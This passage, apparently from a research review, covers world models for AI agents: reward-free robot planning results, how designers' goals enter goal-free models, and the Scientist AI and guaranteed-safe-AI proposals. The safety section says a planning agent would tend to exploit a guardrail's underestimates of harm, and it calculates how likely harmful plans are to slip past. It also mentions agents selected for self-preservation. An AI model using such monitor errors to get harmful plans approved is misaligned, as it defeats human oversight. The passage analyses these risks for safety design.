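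An agent with a narrower range of goals can remain wrong about anything those goals don't depend on. Lu and colleagues give the example of a web task whose success depends on one critical step, such as logging in or submitting an order form. An agent can complete the task with a completely wrong model of parts of the site it never needs. The researchers therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its choices show that it has that transition's probability about right, but not whether it is right about the others.

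Even an agent with many goals may not learn about rare events. If the bridge collapsed only 1% of the time, there would be a 78% chance of no collapses in 25 crossings. An optimal agent would step left for every $k$, as it would if the bridge never collapsed. Any probability of collapse below about 2.7% leads to the same choices. With 100 crossings, the chance of at least one collapse rises to 63%, and the agent has to take the risk into account. A rare event can still matter a great deal, as in Lobel and Parr's example of the dead end.

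The theorem also concerns a fixed policy that can handle each goal as soon as it is given. An agent that can practise every new goal by trial and error could succeed without learning the dynamics in advance.

An agent that has to cope with changes in the environment itself needs to know more than the transition probabilities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes well with a wide enough range of such changes. Suppose two features of the environment always change together because one causes the other. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination, which is enough to plan for any goal. But the agent can't tell from them which feature is the cause, and it would need to know that if someone began to control one of the features directly.

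## Can a model trained without any goal support a capable agent?

Robots can now pick up and move objects in unfamiliar rooms using world models trained without rewards. The user supplies a goal afterwards, usually as a photograph of the desired result. These agents do best on short tasks, or when someone breaks a longer task into steps. A model trained without rewards still isn't neutral, because people's goals influence which data it learns from and which errors count.

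### Robot control from unlabelled recordings

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict its own representation of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the representation of the next frame after a given movement. The training used no rewards, task names or labels of success.

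To set a task, the researchers gave the robot a photograph of the goal, and the cross-entropy method took 16 seconds to choose each action. They tested robots in two labs that do not appear in the training data. For comparison they used Octo, a policy that had learned from over a million robot trajectories. They fine-tuned it on the full dataset from which their own 62 hours came, to imitate the actions that led to a given image. The table averages ten trials in each lab:

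| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per figure, only the large differences are reliable. The robot also had help in the pick-and-place tasks from three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and finally in place. It switched between them on a fixed schedule.

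Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed that help and gave the robot only the final photograph. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,692 hours of recorded actions by 12 kinds of robot. They also tested two vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements:

| Task | RoboJEPA | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
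|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 5% | 22% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 53% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues present the policies' scores as context, because an instruction and a photograph specify a task differently. They suspect that the policies fail at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data, which is mostly pick-and-place tasks. On pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 succeeded about twice as often as the world model.

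DINO-WM learned from recorded trajectories in simulation. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that it reached the state shown in a goal image in 90% to 98% of trials on four tasks. They also trained the competing models without rewards, so we can't tell from this result how DINO-WM compares with task-trained agents. One competitor, TD-MPC2, normally learns from rewards and scored zero on all four tasks without them.

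### Prediction and policy learning on the same data

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, made a more controlled comparison. They recorded a dot moving around two rooms joined by a door, and gave six methods the same 3 million transitions, without rewards. Four learned policies for reaching any given goal. The fifth, HILP, learned a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving in any direction through that representation. The sixth, PLDM, learned only to predict, and used its predictions to plan a way to the goal.

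With plentiful, varied data, PLDM did worst, succeeding 80% of the time, while the others succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. With recordings in which the dot never passed through the door, PLDM's success rate fell to 34%, but the four goal-reaching policies fell further, to between 8% and 26%. HILP still succeeded every time, so a good representation helped more here than a predictive model did.

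All the methods could master a single fixed maze, but after training on several mazes, only PLDM reliably navigated new ones. But it was about 100 times slower than the policies, and all of these tests involved simple navigation.

### Reaching distant goals

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) examined why planning towards a final image often fails. They used 16 simulated robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Their main model combined a small predictor with V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the video encoder. With five-step rollouts and replanning after every step, it succeeded in 30% of episodes. Rollouts of 30 steps raised this to 47% with the same amount of computation. Success reached 76% when the planner was given images from an expert's solution, each showing the scene five steps ahead, instead of the final image.

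The planner had the same difficulty with a perfect model. Using the real simulator and five-step rollouts, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead, but only 41% when the target was 20 steps ahead. The planner's score is the distance to the target, which is misleading when the robot has to make a detour, such as moving its gripper into position before it can grasp. Most of the difficulty with distant goals therefore came from the score and the length of the rollouts. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range over which it ranked actions reliably.

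The 76% result depends partly on the expert's images, which contain much of the solution. The learned dynamics were also essential. In a related test, a planner that used the same kind of images but an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of episodes.

The representation can matter as much as the predictor. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of 35% for V-JEPA 2.1 on robot-arm tasks with visual goals. A better predictor raised it to 58%, and the full system, which divides a scene into objects, reached 86%. In the weaker systems, the measured distance to the goal image tracked the gripper's real distance to its goal less closely.

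### How goals enter a model whose loss contains none

The choice of training data can reflect a goal even when the loss includes no task. Assran and colleagues filtered 1.4 million hours of YouTube video to resemble the training videos of four benchmarks, and later evaluated the model on all four. They also tuned by hand how often the model saw each source. Their choice of videos favoured certain kinds of human activity. They excluded the benchmarks' validation videos, so the evaluation was still fair, and in a test on a smaller model the filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points.

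Goals also influence what the model can observe. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer the direction of the robot's movements from the image, and the researchers tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. The encoder then determines which details remain. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINO-WM's grid of features with a single summary vector for the whole image, the success rate on PushT fell from 90% to 44%. They had chosen the grid because navigation and handling objects require spatial detail.

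The loss also gives some errors more weight than others, even if its formula treats every part of the image alike. V-JEPA 2-AC represents an image as a grid of 16 × 16 patches, so a cup that covers four patches contributes 1.6% of the loss terms. Moving the camera closer would increase that share. The length of the training rollouts has a similar effect. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models on two-step rollouts, and smaller models often beat larger ones when the robot had to reach around an obstacle. Because this task required long predictions, they changed the last phase of training to use ten-step rollouts and sharper images. Success then rose much more steadily with computing power. Some methods put goals into the training signal itself. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a method that makes the model decision-aware by shaping the representation so that distances approximate a state's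 value for reaching a goal.

The planner determines what the model is used for. Sobal and colleagues changed the sign of the planner's score, which made PLDM flee a pursuer instead of approaching a target. It escaped more successfully than HILP, with no further training. The goal image can also contain part of the answer. To photograph a robot gripping an object, someone has to put the object in the gripper first, and *EpicWorldModel* (2026) notes that such images may provide information unavailable in real use.

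These choices affect what a model predicts accurately, but they don't give it a goal, even when designers make them for a particular use.

### Predicting the people in the data

Goals can enter a model more directly when it learns from recordings of behaviour, because what happens in them depends on both the environment and whoever was acting. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things a model could learn:

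- an environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions;
- an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations;
- a joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent acts in a particular environment.

A joint model can be much simpler than an environment model. In one example, a hidden switch is either on or off. One action resets it at random and the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets an unreliable reading. If readings are right 80% of the time and the agent gets a reading of "on" after resetting the switch, there is an 80% chance that it is on. Leaving it alone and getting the same reading again raises this to 94%, and doing so once more raises it to 98.5%. Each further reading can change the probability again, so an exact environment model needs infinitely many states.

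Now suppose all the recordings come from a controller that never leaves the switch alone more than twice before resetting it. Five states are then enough to predict the recordings as well as possible. But a model with just these five states has no basis for predicting what would happen if another agent left the switch alone for longer. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact model learned from recorded behaviour may describe that behaviour and not the full environment. Their result concerns ideal models, and they did not test whether trained networks do this.

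A model can also be wrong about actions that are common in the data. Suppose the bridge has a crack on 30% of days and collapses only on those days. The people in the recordings could see the crack, but it isn't visible in the videos. They crossed only on safe days, so every recorded crossing succeeded, and a model trained on these videos would predict that crossing is always safe. That is true for the people in the recordings, but an agent that relies on the camera would fall into the river on 30% of its crossings. More recordings of the same people would not correct the error.

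V-JEPA 2's first stage of training used video without any record of actions, so the model had to learn about people and their surroundings together. It learned something about what people do. Assran and colleagues trained a small network to use the frozen model's outputs to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among the network's five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

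Zhu points out that a joint distribution over actions and observations contains both a policy and a dynamics model. It serves as a world model when used to predict the next observation, and as a policy that imitates the people in the data when used to predict the next action. This suggests that a sufficiently good predictor of human behaviour can act as though it had human goals, even though its loss included no goal.

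### Safety proposals that separate knowledge from goals

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors want to avoid the risks of goal-directed AI by building systems that have no goals of their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that agents tend to be selected for self-preservation, and that systems trained to imitate people may inherit human faults. They propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates causal theories about the world, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. One use would be as a guardrail around a more agentic system.

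A guardrail has to estimate accurately the harm that a proposed action could cause, but it can be imprecise about much else. Suppose it blocks any plan with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Models A and B put the bridge's risk of collapse at 20% and 50%, so both would block the crossing, although they lead a reward-seeking planner to different choices. The dangerous errors are underestimates of harm. An agent that searches for plans that pass the check would tend to find those errors, as planners do when they exploit a world model. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans, its errors are independent, and an agent submits 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The concern that agents would find these errors is an inference from how planners behave, not a result from testing Scientist AI.

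The world model would probably also have to predict people and other AI systems, since many harms depend on how they react. It would then contain knowledge of how goal-directed agents act, which someone could use to produce such actions. Adding a planner also makes a predictive model part of an agent. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, only predicts, but a search procedure can use its predictions to choose movements. Bengio and co-authors anticipate that agentic behaviour could emerge unexpectedly and outline strategies to guard against it.

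In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a related approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks for a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The proof doesn't cover events that the model leaves out, so the model has to allow for every way the system could violate the specification in reality.

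Such a model can be imprecise as long as it is cautious. Suppose it places the bridge's risk of collapse only between 10% and 60%, but models the road correctly. It can still be used to prove that a traveller who takes the road will not fall into the river. If the model omits the possibility that the river floods the road, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the traveller may drown.

Both proposals keep goals out of the predictive component, but they still depend on people's values because someone has to decide what counts as harm or write the specification. That decision determines where the world model must be accurate.

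### The case for a separate model, and the case against

Engineers can examine a separate model's predictions without running the whole agent. Assran and colleagues did this for V-JEPA 2-AC by mapping how its score changed with different movements. In one case the gripper had to move 10 cm to reach the goal, but a movement of about 5 cm scored best. The model got the direction right but underestimated the distance.

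Reading the predictions directly is harder. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that models of this type output vectors rather than readable images. Researchers can train a decoder to turn the vectors into video, but the decoder may add details of its own. RoboJEPA's decoder has to generate three of every four frames itself, so smooth motion in its videos doesn't prove that the world model predicted that motion.

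A separate model is also easier to reuse for new goals, as the fleeing agent showed, but it may not work well with new objects. DINO-WM reached 82% of its goals when the wall and door were in new positions, but only 34% when it had to push objects with unfamiliar shapes.

The main objection is that a model with limited capacity has to leave something out, and without a goal it may leave out the wrong things. Assran and colleagues reply that a model that predicts representations can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. But such a model selects details for being predictable, and those may not be the ones relevant to a goal. It might keep a flickering sign beside a bridge, because the flicker has a learnable pattern, and lose a faint crack that makes the bridge collapse.

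Another reply is that larger models will have to leave out less. RoboJEPA's prediction error fell smoothly as training used more computing power, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Models with lower error generally planned better, but in simulation none could push an object towards a target until training reached about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models are already close to the lowest error their data allow, so further progress will probably require more varied recordings.

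Training may still favour models shaped by a task. A developer who needs a robot for one job has little reason to pay for general knowledge, and the policies did better than the world models at pick-and-place and in the two rooms with plentiful data. The switch example suggests that training may also favour narrow models because a network that learns only the recorded behaviour needs far fewer states than one that learns the whole environment. Both points are inferences about what developers and networks will tend to do. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests an opposing pressure, since an agent that succeeds at enough long and varied goals must choose actions that reflect the environment's true dynamics.

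Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. Alrasheed and colleagues had a task-trained policy propose eight action sequences at each step, then used a world model to pick the one whose predicted result was closest to the next image from an expert's solution. This raised success on the 16 tasks from 65% to 77%. When an untrained predictor chose instead, the robot did worse than with the policy alone. On variants of familiar tasks, the trained model raised success from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the model could only choose among the policy's proposals.
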